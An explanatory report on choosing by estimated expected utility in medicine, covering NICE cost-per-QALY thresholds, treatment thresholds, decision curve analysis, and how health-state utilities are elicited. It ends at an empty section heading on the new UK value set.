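# Choosing by Expected Utility When the Utilities Are Poorly Known, with Cases from Medicine

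## What does it mean to choose by estimated expected utility net of cost?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. The chooser gives each possible outcome a number for how good it would be (its utility). For each action, the chooser multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Economists have used the theory to describe and predict what people do, while philosophers mostly discuss it as a standard for what people ought to do. Doctors and health economists also mostly treat it as a standard, often called decision analysis, when they compare treatments and advise health services on which ones to buy.

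Nobody in these settings knows the true numbers. Trials and surveys supply estimates, and treatments cost money. The rule people can actually apply is therefore a modified one: estimate how good each action's outcomes would be, weight them by their estimated probabilities, subtract the cost, and take the action that comes out highest. In symbols, choose the action *a* that maximises

Σ p̂(s|a)·û(s) − c(a)

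Here *s* is a possible outcome, such as recovery with a limp, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The term p̂(s|a) is the estimated probability of outcome *s* if the decision-maker takes action *a*, and û(s) is the estimated utility of that outcome, on a scale where differences can be compared. The cost of the action, c(a), is on the same scale. The hats mark estimates. Without the hats and the cost, the formula is expected utility as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, a weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes.

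The probability term can be read in two ways, and the difference matters a good deal in medicine. Evidential decision theorists read "the probability of *s* given *a*" as an ordinary conditional probability, which reflects how strongly the act and the outcome are associated. Causal decision theorists want it to reflect what the act would bring about. The two readings usually agree, but a careless estimate can make them differ. If healthier people are more likely to take a drug, the survival rate among its users will overstate how much it would help a patient about to start it.

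Health economists usually measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They calculate QALYs by multiplying years of life by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses this unit when it advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund.

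An invented patient with a painful condition can have an operation or stay on tablets. The operation has a 90% chance of giving her ten years at a quality of life of 0.8, which is 8 QALYs, and a 10% chance of a complication that leaves her five years at 0.6, which is 3 QALYs. On tablets she has an even chance of ten years at 0.8 or ten years at 0.6.

- Operation: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 QALYs
- Tablets: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.0 QALYs

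Before cost, the operation is ahead by half a QALY. (A real appraisal would also discount future years; NICE currently takes 3.5% a year off both health effects and costs.)

### What the axioms establish

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known argument for averaging in this way. *The Status of Preference Axioms in Expected Utility* (Wakker, Timmermans and colleagues, 1998) restates their theorem for medical readers. A person's preferences among gambles with known probabilities satisfy four conditions if and only if every outcome can be given a utility number such that the person ranks the gambles by expected utility.

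Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, the person either prefers one or considers them equally good. Transitivity requires that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Continuity requires that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they consider some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Independence, the most disputed condition, requires that if the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with any third gamble in the same proportion does not change that preference.

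The theorem also determines what kind of scale utility has to be. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which option is best, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is warmest. Other changes can alter the choice, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose being dry and unburdened is worth 10, being dry with an umbrella 5, and being wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three numbers are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. So a patient's ranking of outcomes is not enough to apply the rule, which also requires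 the sizes of the gaps between them, and those are much harder to find out.

The axioms do not help us find the utilities. Wakker and colleagues compare them to the syntax of a language, because they establish that probabilities and utilities are the right terms for a risky decision but not what values those terms should take. A patient who consistently considered a mild headache worse than death could satisfy all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also started from a person's preferences and derived utilities from them, whereas a health service that applies the formula starts from estimated utilities and derives what to prefer. If the estimates are wrong, its choices can be coherent and still bad for patients.

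The axioms also do not justify the QALY. As Wakker and colleagues stress, they concern one person facing uncertainty, and adding up benefits across people, time or attributes such as length and quality of life requires further assumptions. The QALY assumes, among other things, that people would give up the same share of their remaining life for full health however long that remaining life is, and that the value of a year in one state of health does not depend on the states before and after it. NICE accepts that such assumptions may fail in a particular case and asks for evidence when they do. Outside specified exceptions, it also counts an extra QALY equally whoever receives it, which is a judgement about fairness that cannot be derived from theorems about individual preference.

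Some critics think the axioms do little to justify the theory. B. J. Cohen argued in *Medical Decision Making* that consistency alone cannot make a choice rational and that the theory must be justified in terms of goals. Wakker and colleagues agree that goals are necessary, but in addition to the axioms, and they still hold that expected utility should be the normative basis for medical decisions. Their position seems right, though someone who fully accepts the form of the rule can still doubt every number that goes into it.

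### Putting cost on the same scale as benefit

The operation costs £12,000 more than the tablets. Pounds and QALYs are different units, so subtracting this extra cost requires an exchange rate, the number of pounds that count as equal to one QALY. Dividing the extra cost by that rate converts it into QALYs.

At £20,000 per QALY, the extra £12,000 is worth 0.6 QALY, so the operation's net gain is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 QALY. At £30,000 per QALY, the same money is worth 0.4 QALY, and the net gain is +0.1 QALY. Changing only the amount of money a QALY is taken to be worth reverses the decision, even though the patient, the surgeon and the evidence are the same.

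The verdict changes at £24,000, which is the cost divided by the gain. Health economists call this figure the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio and usually compare it with a threshold instead of computing a net gain. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out that the two methods are mathematically equivalent.

When a health service has a fixed budget, money spent on the operation cannot go to other patients, so the exchange rate should reflect how much health those patients lose. NICE takes this view in its manual but adds that it lacks complete information about the costs and QALYs of competing programmes, so it uses a range. For years the range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained, and in April 2026 it became £25,000 to £35,000 for standard technology appraisals. The operation fell in the middle of the old range.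 It now passes at both ends, with a net gain of +0.02 QALY at the lower rate, which is only just enough, and +0.16 at the higher. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, the range is £100,000 to £300,000.

The increase followed a government decision made partly for reasons other than health. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* calls the threshold a matter of public policy and proposes that ministers be able to set it, taking account of industrial policy, economic growth and investment. The drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, had pressed for a rise. Its *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* cites a Treasury value of £70,000 per QALY, at which the operation would have a net gain of 0.33 QALY. Elected ministers may well be the right people to set the threshold, but their choice does not change how much health other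 patients lose. If the health service gives up one QALY for every £20,000 it diverts, the operation lowers total health by 0.1 QALY, whatever the threshold.

NICE combines the rule with judgement and has no exact cut-off. Below £25,000 per QALY, the decision normally rests on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Above that, the committee also considers how certain the estimate is, what benefits it leaves out and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, it requires an increasingly strong case. A committee may recommend a treatment whose net health benefit is negative, for example because the disease is severe. The range therefore matters most for treatments near its edges. NICE expects the higher range to add three to five medicines a year to the roughly 70 it already recommends.

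### Four faults in a utility estimate

The estimate û(s) can go wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The mildest fault is noise, which shrinks as more patients are added to the trial. Suppose the half-QALY gain comes from a small trial whose error is as likely to be upward as downward, with a standard deviation of 0.1 QALY. At £25,000 per QALY, the operation has to gain at least 0.48 QALY to be worth its cost. If the error follows a bell curve and there is no other evidence, there is roughly a 42% chance that the true gain is below that threshold. At £35,000 per QALY, the operation needs to gain only 0.34 QALY, and the chance drops to about 6%. NICE asks analysts to do this kind of calculation by giving each imprecise input a distribution and working out how probable it is that the true values would reverse the decision.

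Adding more patients to a trial does not correct a biased estimate, one whose error tends in a particular direction. In some drug trials, doctors allow patients in the control group to switch to the new drug. Analysts may then drop the switchers from the comparison, a method that NICE warns is very susceptible to selection bias. If the patients who switch are mainly those getting worse, the remaining controls are healthier than the original group, and the analysis underestimates the drug's benefit. A trial ten times the size, analysed in the same way, would have the same bias but appear more precise.

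An estimate can also be accurate about everything it covers but leave out something that matters. NICE prefers to weight states of health using a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. It doesn't ask about fertility. If a treatment made a patient infertile, her score would fall only to the extent that the loss affected one of those five areas, for example by causing depression. NICE recognises the general problem and lets its committees consider factors that the estimated QALY leaves out, but this helps only when a committee member or someone giving evidence notices what is missing.

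Noise, bias and omission all presuppose a right answer that the estimate misses, and sometimes there may be none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more or less good than that of a happy libertine, and notes that there may be no good answer, although assigning utilities forces a comparison. A patient with cancer of the larynx, weighing her voice against extra years of life, may be in the same position. Wakker and colleagues observe that people often lack pre-defined values, and that on one view, questioning them constructs preferences more than it measures them. Careful discussion might bring this patient to a number, but the number may not have existed beforehand, and another equally careful discussion might have produced a different one. In that case the problem is the demand for a single figure, which a larger survey would not fix.

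An error in a probability distorts the total just as an error in a utility does, because the formula multiplies the two. In the umbrella example, with the original utilities, a walker who believes rain is 60% likely should take the umbrella, but if the true figure is 40%, leaving it is better by 6 to 5. Similarly, if the operation's risk of the complication is 20% instead of 10%, its expected benefit falls from 7.5 QALYs to 7.0, and it loses its advantage over the tablets. An error in the complication's utility alone would have to be 5 QALYs to have the same effect, because the formula multiplies that utility by only 0.1. For a rare but terrible outcome, a small error in the probability can therefore matter more than a large one in the utility.

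### When a decision is high-stakes

In this report, a decision is high-stakes when a mistake can cause a large, irreversible loss and the chooser will not make enough similar decisions for good and bad luck to average out. The patient's decision about the operation is high-stakes because she cannot return to the tablets and her previous health if the operation goes wrong, and she will not face the same choice another hundred times.

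This bears on a popular defence of the rule, that maximising expected utility is a good policy in the long run. By the laws of large numbers, the average result of many independent, identical gambles is very likely to be close to the expected value of a single gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several objections. People make many of their important decisions only once or a few times. Successive trials are also often not independent. For example, a patient who stays ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay ill after the next, because resistant bacteria may have spread. And even in the long run, a favourable average is highly probable but not certain.

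None of this refutes the rule for single choices. Wakker and colleagues point out that expected utility is basically a theory of single decisions, and that its axioms don't involve repetition. They recall a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused one even bet to win $200 or lose $100 but said he would accept a series of them. Someone who dislikes losses enough can decline the single bet and still maximise expected utility, because the utilities already include that dislike. A one-off decision therefore depends more on the utilities being right. A patient deciding once has to know how bad the bad outcome would be for her, whereas someone who makes a long series of small bets and cares only about the total can add up the money.

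Institutions repeat their decisions, which evens out luck but not errors in the estimates they rely on. A hospital that performs the operation a thousand times uses the same estimate of a 10% risk for every patient. If the estimate is right, about a hundred patients will have the complication. But if the true risk is 20%, about two hundred will, and the thousand patients will have done no better, on average, than they would have on the tablets.

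## How does the rule decide whether to treat a patient?

The patient choosing between an operation and tablets knew her diagnosis, but doctors often have to decide on a treatment before they have one. For example, when someone arrives breathless with chest pain and the scan is inconclusive, the doctor must decide whether to give blood thinners without knowing if there is a clot. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, used expected utility to derive a treatment threshold for such cases. The threshold is the probability of disease above which treating has a higher expected utility than not treating.

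Their model is deliberately simple. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that it assumes the patient either has one particular disease or does not, that an effective treatment exists, and that the doctor has to decide while still unsure. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first. This gives two thresholds, between which the doctor should test before deciding.

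### From four utilities to one threshold

The patient may or may not have the disease, and the doctor may or may not treat, so four outcomes are possible. The utilities here are invented.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | U₁ = 0.80 | U₂ = 0.97 |
| Not treated | U₃ = 0.50 | U₄ = 1.00 |

If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected utilities are:

- Treating: p·U₁ + (1 − p)·U₂
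- Not treating: p·U₃ + (1 − p)·U₄

Subtracting the second from the first leaves p·(U₁ − U₃) − (1 − p)·(U₄ − U₂). The first bracket is the benefit of treating someone who is ill, B, which is 0.30 here. It already allows for the side effects that sick patients suffer. The second bracket is the harm of treating someone who is not ill, H, which is 0.03. Treating is better when p·B is greater than (1 − p)·H, and the two are equal at

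p* = H / (H + B)

With these numbers the threshold is 0.03/0.33, or about 9%. At exactly this probability, one of every eleven patients treated has the disease, and that patient gains as much as the other ten lose in total.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. If a doctor overestimates both by the same factor, the threshold doesn't change. For the same reason, a doctor can name a threshold without putting a number on any outcome.

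The formula leaves out money. If treating each patient costs *c*, converted to the same scale as H and B, the threshold rises to (H + c)/(H + B). A cost of 0.02 would raise it from 9% to 15%.

### How an error in utility becomes an error in treatment

Suppose the harm is really 0.10, perhaps because the trials enrolled people less prone to bleeding than this doctor's patients. The correct threshold is 0.10/0.40, or 25%. A doctor who still uses 9% will treat everyone whose probability of disease lies between 9% and 25%, all of whom would have a higher expected utility without treatment.

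For a patient with a 15% probability of disease, the doctor expects treatment to bring a gain of 0.15 × 0.30 − 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.02. With the true harm, the result is 0.15 × 0.30 − 0.85 × 0.10, a loss of 0.04. The loss is largest, about 0.06, just above the mistaken threshold and falls to zero at a 25% probability of disease.

The error changes no decision outside that band. A specialist clinic whose patients nearly all have a 60% probability of disease could be badly wrong about the harm and still treat the right people, but a screening programme might have most of its patients inside the band. The opposite mistake, believing the harm is 0.10 when it is 0.03, leaves patients inside the band wrongly untreated, though a patient with a 15% probability of disease loses only 0.02.

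### Net benefit and decision curves

A hospital thinking of adopting a model that predicts disease has a wider question, which is whether using the model would do more good than treating everyone or treating no one. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to answer it from the data used to test the model, without collecting utilities separately. They start from the threshold. Someone who would accept treatment at a 10% probability of disease is, by the formula above, treating a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. That ratio makes it possible to subtract the unnecessary treatments from the necessary ones:

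net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

Here *n* is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of treated patients with the disease, FP (false positives) is the number of treated patients without it, and p_t is the threshold.

Suppose a rule leads doctors to treat 280 of 1,000 patients, of whom 80 have the disease and 200 do not.

- At a threshold of 10%: 0.08 − 0.20 × (0.10/0.90) = 0.058
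- At a threshold of 25%: 0.08 − 0.20 × (0.25/0.75) = 0.013

The first result is as good as finding and treating 58 sick people per 1,000 with no unnecessary treatment, and the second is as good as finding and treating 13. The same 280 people are treated in both calculations, and only the weight on unnecessary treatment differs. Above a threshold of about 29%, the rule is worse than treating nobody.

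*Tailored Bayes* (Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues, 2021) shows that multiplying net benefit by B gives the gain in expected utility per patient over treating no one. With B at 0.30, this rule gains 0.018 per patient if the harm is 0.03, but 0.004 if the harm is 0.10. A hospital that assumed a harm of 0.03 when it was 0.10 would overstate the rule's value more than fourfold, even if it had counted every true and false positive correctly.

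In practice the threshold also determines whom doctors treat. To draw a decision curve, researchers plot a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, assuming at each one that doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk reaches it. They add a line for treating everyone and another, always at zero, for treating no one. The model is worth considering at the thresholds where its curve lies above both lines.

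Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate this with an invented study of men who have a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One man in ten has a high-grade cancer, and the "treatment" is a biopsy. Using the model is better than sending every man for a biopsy, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, which only someone extremely worried about missing a cancer would hold. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. The curve stops at 20% because Vickers and his colleagues think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before a biopsy.

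Net benefit can rank tests differently from accuracy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two tests for a condition that 20% of patients have. The first test detects 95% of cases but wrongly flags half of the people without the condition. The second detects half of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the people without the condition. The first test gives the wrong answer for 41% of patients and the second for 14%. Yet at a threshold of 5%, which suits a dangerous disease with a mild treatment, the first has a net benefit of 0.169 and the second 0.098. They tie at a threshold of 20%, and above that the second has the higher net benefit.

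Errors in probability can also lead to the wrong decision. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all the model's predictions by ten. The men would stay in the same order of risk, so a measure based on ranking would not change. But a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and decline a biopsy he should have had.

### Several outcomes and many decisions

A standard decision curve concerns one yes-or-no outcome and one decision. In *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025) evaluate models that predict how severely dehydrated a patient is. They split the severity scale into a series of yes-or-no questions and averaged the net benefit for each question over the thresholds that different clinicians might hold. They then averaged across the questions, weighting each by its clinical importance. On data from a hospital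 in Bangladesh, two newer models did better on this measure than the World Health Organization's criteria, treating everyone, or treating no one.

However, averaging over thresholds is risky. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares decision curves with Brier curves, a similar method from computer science. The two methods always favour the same model at any single threshold, but neither allows comparisons or sums across thresholds without further assumptions. This is because net benefit sets the value of treating one sick patient at 1, however much that patient gains.

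*The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of patients. In one group, treatment does little good and little harm, and the threshold is 10%. In the other, both the benefit and the harm are a matter of life and death, and the threshold is 11%. A plain average gives the groups equal weight, although a mistake hardly matters in the first. Quintana and colleagues' measure is open to the same objection, because its weights distinguish between outcomes but not between patients who gain different amounts.

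The 2026 proposal covers a range of decisions that might follow from one risk score, such as whether to offer statins, advice on exercise or more frequent check-ups. It weights each threshold by B·H/(B + H), which is large only when the benefit B and the harm H are both large. After this weighting, each decision contributes B times its true positives minus H times its false positives, as in an ordinary expected utility calculation. If a lifestyle programme does half as much good as statins, for example, its net benefit counts for half as much. Decision curves were attractive because nobody had to state how large B and H were, but adding up several decisions requires estimating them, at least relative to one another.

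### How far apart doctors' estimates are

All this would matter less if clinicians roughly agreed on B and H. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) reports a web survey about pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and acute myeloid leukaemia. The researchers recruited 41 people by email from the University of South Florida and an evidence-based medicine discussion group. All but two were practising physicians, and 38 had treated an embolism. About a third specialised in blood diseases and cancer, because the researchers invited those specialists first.

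Before describing any patient, the researchers asked respondents for a quick, intuitive assessment of the benefits and harms of treating an embolism. Among the 40 who gave a usable answer, the ratio of benefit to harm (B/H) ranged from 0.6 to 25, with a median of 3. The rule is to treat when the probability of a clot is above 1/(1 + B/H), so the threshold is about 63% for the lowest ratio, 25% for the median and about 4% for the highest. If a patient had a 30% probability of a clot, the respondent with the highest ratio would have to treat and the one with the lowest would have to withhold treatment to be consistent with their own answers.

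The group was small and was not a random sample of doctors. Some of the spread may also come from respondents picturing different patients, since the question didn't describe one. The results are good evidence that clinicians can differ widely when they answer without preparation, but weaker evidence of how much they would differ after studying a case.

### Do doctors decide this way?

A common objection to the threshold is that doctors do not use it. In *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* (2012), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, including Pauker, applied the formula to embolism. They took untreated mortality to be 25% and estimated that the blood thinner heparin lowers it by 17.5 to 22.5 percentage points. In their worst case, the benefit is 17.5 points and the harm is life-threatening bleeding in 5% of patients, so the threshold is 22%. In their best case, it is 1.6%. They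 report that most experts recommend treating only when the probability of embolism exceeds 95%.

One reply is that doctors are trying to avoid regret. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) ask a doctor to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would regret failing to give a treatment the patient turned out to need, and how much they would regret giving a treatment that turned out to be unnecessary. A doctor who answers 60 and 30 considers the first mistake twice as bad as the second, and so has a threshold of 30/(60 + 30), or 33%.

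Regret at missing a sick patient is U₁ − U₃, which is B, and regret at treating a healthy one is U₄ − U₂, which is H. Tsalatsanis and colleagues show that their regret formulas match those of Vickers and Elkin exactly. Minimising average regret always leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility, provided that regret is simply the difference between two utilities. (Minimax regret, which ignores probabilities and looks at the worst case, can lead to a different choice.) The method offers a more natural way of asking for B and H, but it does not produce agreement. When respondents to the 2014 survey answered these two questions about a described embolism patient, their ratios of B to H still ran from 0.75 to 49.5, which implies thresholds from 57% down to 2%.

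The dual-process version departs further from expected utility. It draws on the psychological theory that people decide partly by quick intuition and partly by slower analysis, and it adjusts the threshold by an intuitive sense of benefit and harm, B_I and H_I:

threshold = p* + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (H_I − B_I)/(H + B)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far intuition dominates. When it is 0, the formula reduces to Pauker and Kassirer's. A doctor who recently saw a patient bleed badly may feel that the harm exceeds the benefit, which raises the threshold. With γ at 0.77 and a felt harm 10 percentage points above the felt benefit, the 22% threshold for embolism becomes 97%, close to the 95% that the experts recommend. But if γ is 0.78, the threshold passes 100% and the doctor would never treat. A formula this sensitive to a quantity nobody has measured can reproduce almost any behaviour,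 so the close match with the experts is only weak support for it.

The 2014 survey tested the three versions. Each embolism case gave a 50% probability of a clot. Of the 41 respondents, 40 chose to treat in the basic case, but only 16 did when the researchers made the harm larger relative to the benefit. All three versions predict a change in this direction. Djulbegovic and colleagues then compared each version with the individual choices in both diseases. The regret-based threshold matched the choices slightly better than the expected utility threshold, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The dual-process threshold matched them better than both.

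The comparison put expected utility at a disadvantage. The researchers calculated a single threshold for all respondents from published figures, whereas the other two theories used each respondent's own answers. In the embolism case with the most harm, the stated benefit and harm were also equal, which made the threshold 50%. The stated probability was 50% too, so neither choice had the higher expected utility. The researchers still counted the 25 people who declined to treat as disagreeing with the theory. Because no embolism case had a probability below 50%, the survey cannot show whether doctors would refuse to treat at 10% or 20%, the range in dispute.

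Part of the gap may come from misapplying the formula. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that doctors sometimes define a disease by the event they hope to prevent, such as a second clot. Putting that event into both the probability and the utilities counts it twice. For a patient who has already had one clot, they suggest taking the underlying condition as certain and asking how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment. This threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. If a drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, it is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%, assuming the patient considers a bleed as bad as a clot. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad, the threshold is 5%.

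Even a well-measured gap between the formula and doctors' behaviour would not show which is wrong. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, argue that whether a treatment counts as overuse depends on the theory of rational choice one adopts. They cite an estimate that treating suspected tuberculosis has a benefit-to-harm ratio of about 36, which means treating when the probability of disease is above a threshold of just under 3%. By that standard, a doctor who does not treat a patient with a 20% chance of tuberculosis is undertreating. The doctor may be wrong, or may believe that harm done should count for more than benefit missed. But the ratio covers only illness and death from tuberculosis and its treatment, and a doctor may also worry that months of the wrong drugs would delay the correct diagnosis.

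## Where do medical utility numbers come from, and how much do they vary?

The doctors in the embolism survey estimated the benefit and harm themselves. Health services usually get their estimates from interviews in which patients or members of the public compare states of health. Interviewers use three main kinds of question, and the same person can give a different number for each.

### Three ways of asking

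In a standard gamble, an interviewer might offer a woman with severe arthritis a choice between living with it for the rest of her life and a treatment that will either cure her or kill her at once. The interviewer varies the chance of a cure until the woman finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 90%, and a cure has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the treatment has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so living with arthritis also has a utility of 0.9. The method comes directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, whose continuity condition guarantees that some such chance exists.

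The time trade-off involves no risk. The interviewer asks the respondent how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with arthritis. If she says eight, she would give up two years to be cured, and the utility of living with arthritis is 8/10, or 0.8.

With a rating scale, she marks a point on a line from 0, the worst health she can imagine, to 100, the best. If she puts arthritis at 65 and being dead at 10, rescaling the line so that being dead is 0 and the best health is 1 gives arthritis a utility of (65 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.61.

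These answers are invented, but the standard gamble usually does give the highest utility and the rating scale the lowest. Suppose a £50,000 treatment would free her of arthritis for ten years. It would gain her 1 QALY by the first method, 2 by the second and 3.9 by the third, so a QALY costs £50,000, £25,000 or a little under £13,000. The treatment would fail NICE's usual test, just meet it or pass easily, depending on which question the interviewer asked.

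Known biases explain some of the spread. In a standard gamble, people tend to overreact to a small chance of death, which raises the score. Loss aversion, weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, raises it too. If arthritis is really worth 0.8 to this woman, the gamble offers her a gain of 0.2 or a loss of 0.8. If she counts losses double, she is indifferent when 0.2p = 1.6(1 − p), so her score is 0.89. Ordinary risk aversion also raises the score, but this is not clearly an error, since utilities are supposed to include it. It becomes a distortion when analysts use the score to weight years of life that involve no gamble.

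Loss aversion also raises time trade-off scores, because the years given up are a loss, but time preference lowers them. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year and gives up the last two of ten years loses less than a fifth of what the ten years are worth to her, so her score of 0.8 understates a true weight of about 0.82. The economist Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that the biases in the standard gamble mostly raise scores, while those in the time trade-off partly cancel. If so, time trade-off scores may be closer to the true weights, though mostly by chance.

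A rating scale requires no sacrifice. People avoid the ends of the line and spread their answers along it, so where they mark arthritis can depend on which other conditions they rate at the same time. This makes the gaps between marks hard to interpret, and the expected utility rule depends on those gaps.

The methods sometimes disagree only slightly. When researchers in San Francisco questioned 539 pregnant women about miscarriage and the birth of a child with Down syndrome, the average difference in utility between the two outcomes was 0.11 by standard gamble and 0.09 by time trade-off. However, comparing differences can hide disagreement between methods, because a bias that raises both outcomes' scores equally does not change the difference between them.

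### From a questionnaire to a utility

Interviewing every patient in a trial this way would be slow, so trials usually give patients the EQ-5D questionnaire instead. Patients tick one answer for each of its five areas of health. A formula called a value set then converts the answers into a utility. Researchers derive this formula from interviews with the public, so the utility reflects how the public values the health state the patient described.

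The older version of the questionnaire has three levels of severity and 243 possible states. In its UK value set, which is based on interviews from 1993, a patient with moderate pain and some problems with her usual activities starts from 1 and loses 0.081 for being in less than full health, 0.036 for her activities and 0.123 for the pain, which leaves a utility of 0.760. If she ticks "extreme" pain instead, the deduction for pain rises to 0.386. She also loses another 0.269, which is deducted for any state with an answer at the worst level (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026, *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*). Her utility falls to 0.228. Changing one answer lowers her utility by more than half the distance between full health and death, and about half of that drop comes from the 0.269 deduction, a single term in a statistical model.

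Some states score below zero because people consider them worse than being dead. The ordinary time trade-off cannot capture this, since nobody can give up more than all ten years. The usual remedy is to add ten healthy years before the time in the bad state. Suppose a respondent thinks that ten healthy years followed by ten years in a terrible state are only as good as six healthy years. Then 10 + 10u = 6, and the state has a utility of −0.4. If the respondent would give up all the healthy years, the utility is −1, the lowest value the method allows. The 1993 interviews used a different question, whose raw answers could fall far below −1. The researchers rescaled those answers to make −1 the minimum, so the utilities of the worst states depend partly on a convention.

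It also depends on the study. The 1993 set gives the worst state −0.594. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, published in 2018, provides a set for England based on a newer version of the questionnaire, with five levels and 3,125 states. That set puts the worst state at −0.285 and scores 5.1% of states as worse than dead, compared with over a third in the older set. NICE declined to use it after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. The set that NICE has now adopted puts the worst state at −0.567. The two questionnaires describe the worst state a little differently, but hardly enough to explain a swing this large.

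A value set also averages over people who disagree. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (2024) describes an online method that can produce a value set for a single person, and reports one for each of 874 people. If a patient's own value set differs sharply from the national one, a treatment decision based on the national set may be wrong for her even if it is right for the average respondent.

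### Patients and the public

People who have a condition often rate it higher than people who imagine having it. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance reported average time trade-off scores for kidney dialysis of 0.39 among the public and 0.56 among dialysis patients. In a 1990 comparison, people without a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body) rated life with one at 0.80, while people who had one rated it at 0.92. But of two later attempts to pool the research, one found no significant difference, and the other found that patients gave higher scores, at least by time trade-off and rating scale.

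One explanation is that patients adapt. They learn to manage the condition, take up activities they can still do, and perhaps change what they count as good health. The other is that the public mispredicts what living with the condition would be like. Someone asked to imagine dialysis thinks about the machine and the afternoons lost to treatment, and forgets that most of the week would go on as before.

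Jason Riis and colleagues tested this in 2005 by giving handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people, who recorded their moods at intervals over a week. The two groups reported similar moods, but the healthy people predicted that they would be far less happy on dialysis. This is good evidence that healthy people mispredict how dialysis would affect their mood, but patients care about more than mood. A score of 0.56 means that the average dialysis patient in the 1978 study would have given up more than four of ten years to be healthy, which would be surprising if they had lost little.

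A health service could use patients' values, because patients know what the condition is like, or the public's, because the public pays for the service and any of its members may become patients. Some philosophers also worry that patients who have lowered their expectations will understate what they have lost. NICE uses the public's values. Switching to patients' values would have mixed effects for patients, because higher ratings strengthen the case for keeping people alive with a condition but weaken the case for curing it. With dialysis at 0.56 instead of 0.39, each extra year of life on dialysis counts for more, but each year free of it gains only 0.44 QALY instead of 0.61.

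Disability advocates object to the QALY because they say the public's numbers reflect prejudice or ignorance about disabled lives, and that even accurate numbers should not decide whose life to extend. Suppose two people have the same fatal infection, and one of them uses a wheelchair and has a utility of 0.7. Ten more years count as 7 QALYs for that person and 10 for the other, though each would lose the rest of their life without treatment. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987, since the disabled person suffers the disability and then gets lower priority because of it. A similar objection counted against Oregon's ranking of treatments, which drew on a telephone survey of residents. In 2019 the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, urged the government not to rely on QALYs.

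The objection is strong where treatments extend life, but if we met it by counting a year in a wheelchair as a full 1, a treatment that restores the ability to walk would gain nothing. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American assessment body, reports QALYs alongside a second measure that gives every added year of life the same weight whatever the patient's disability. This removes the penalty on extending disabled people's lives and still credits improvements in health. But the value of being alive in a given state then depends on whether the treatment extended life or improved it, and someone has to decide what to do when the two measures favour different treatments.

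### The new UK value set

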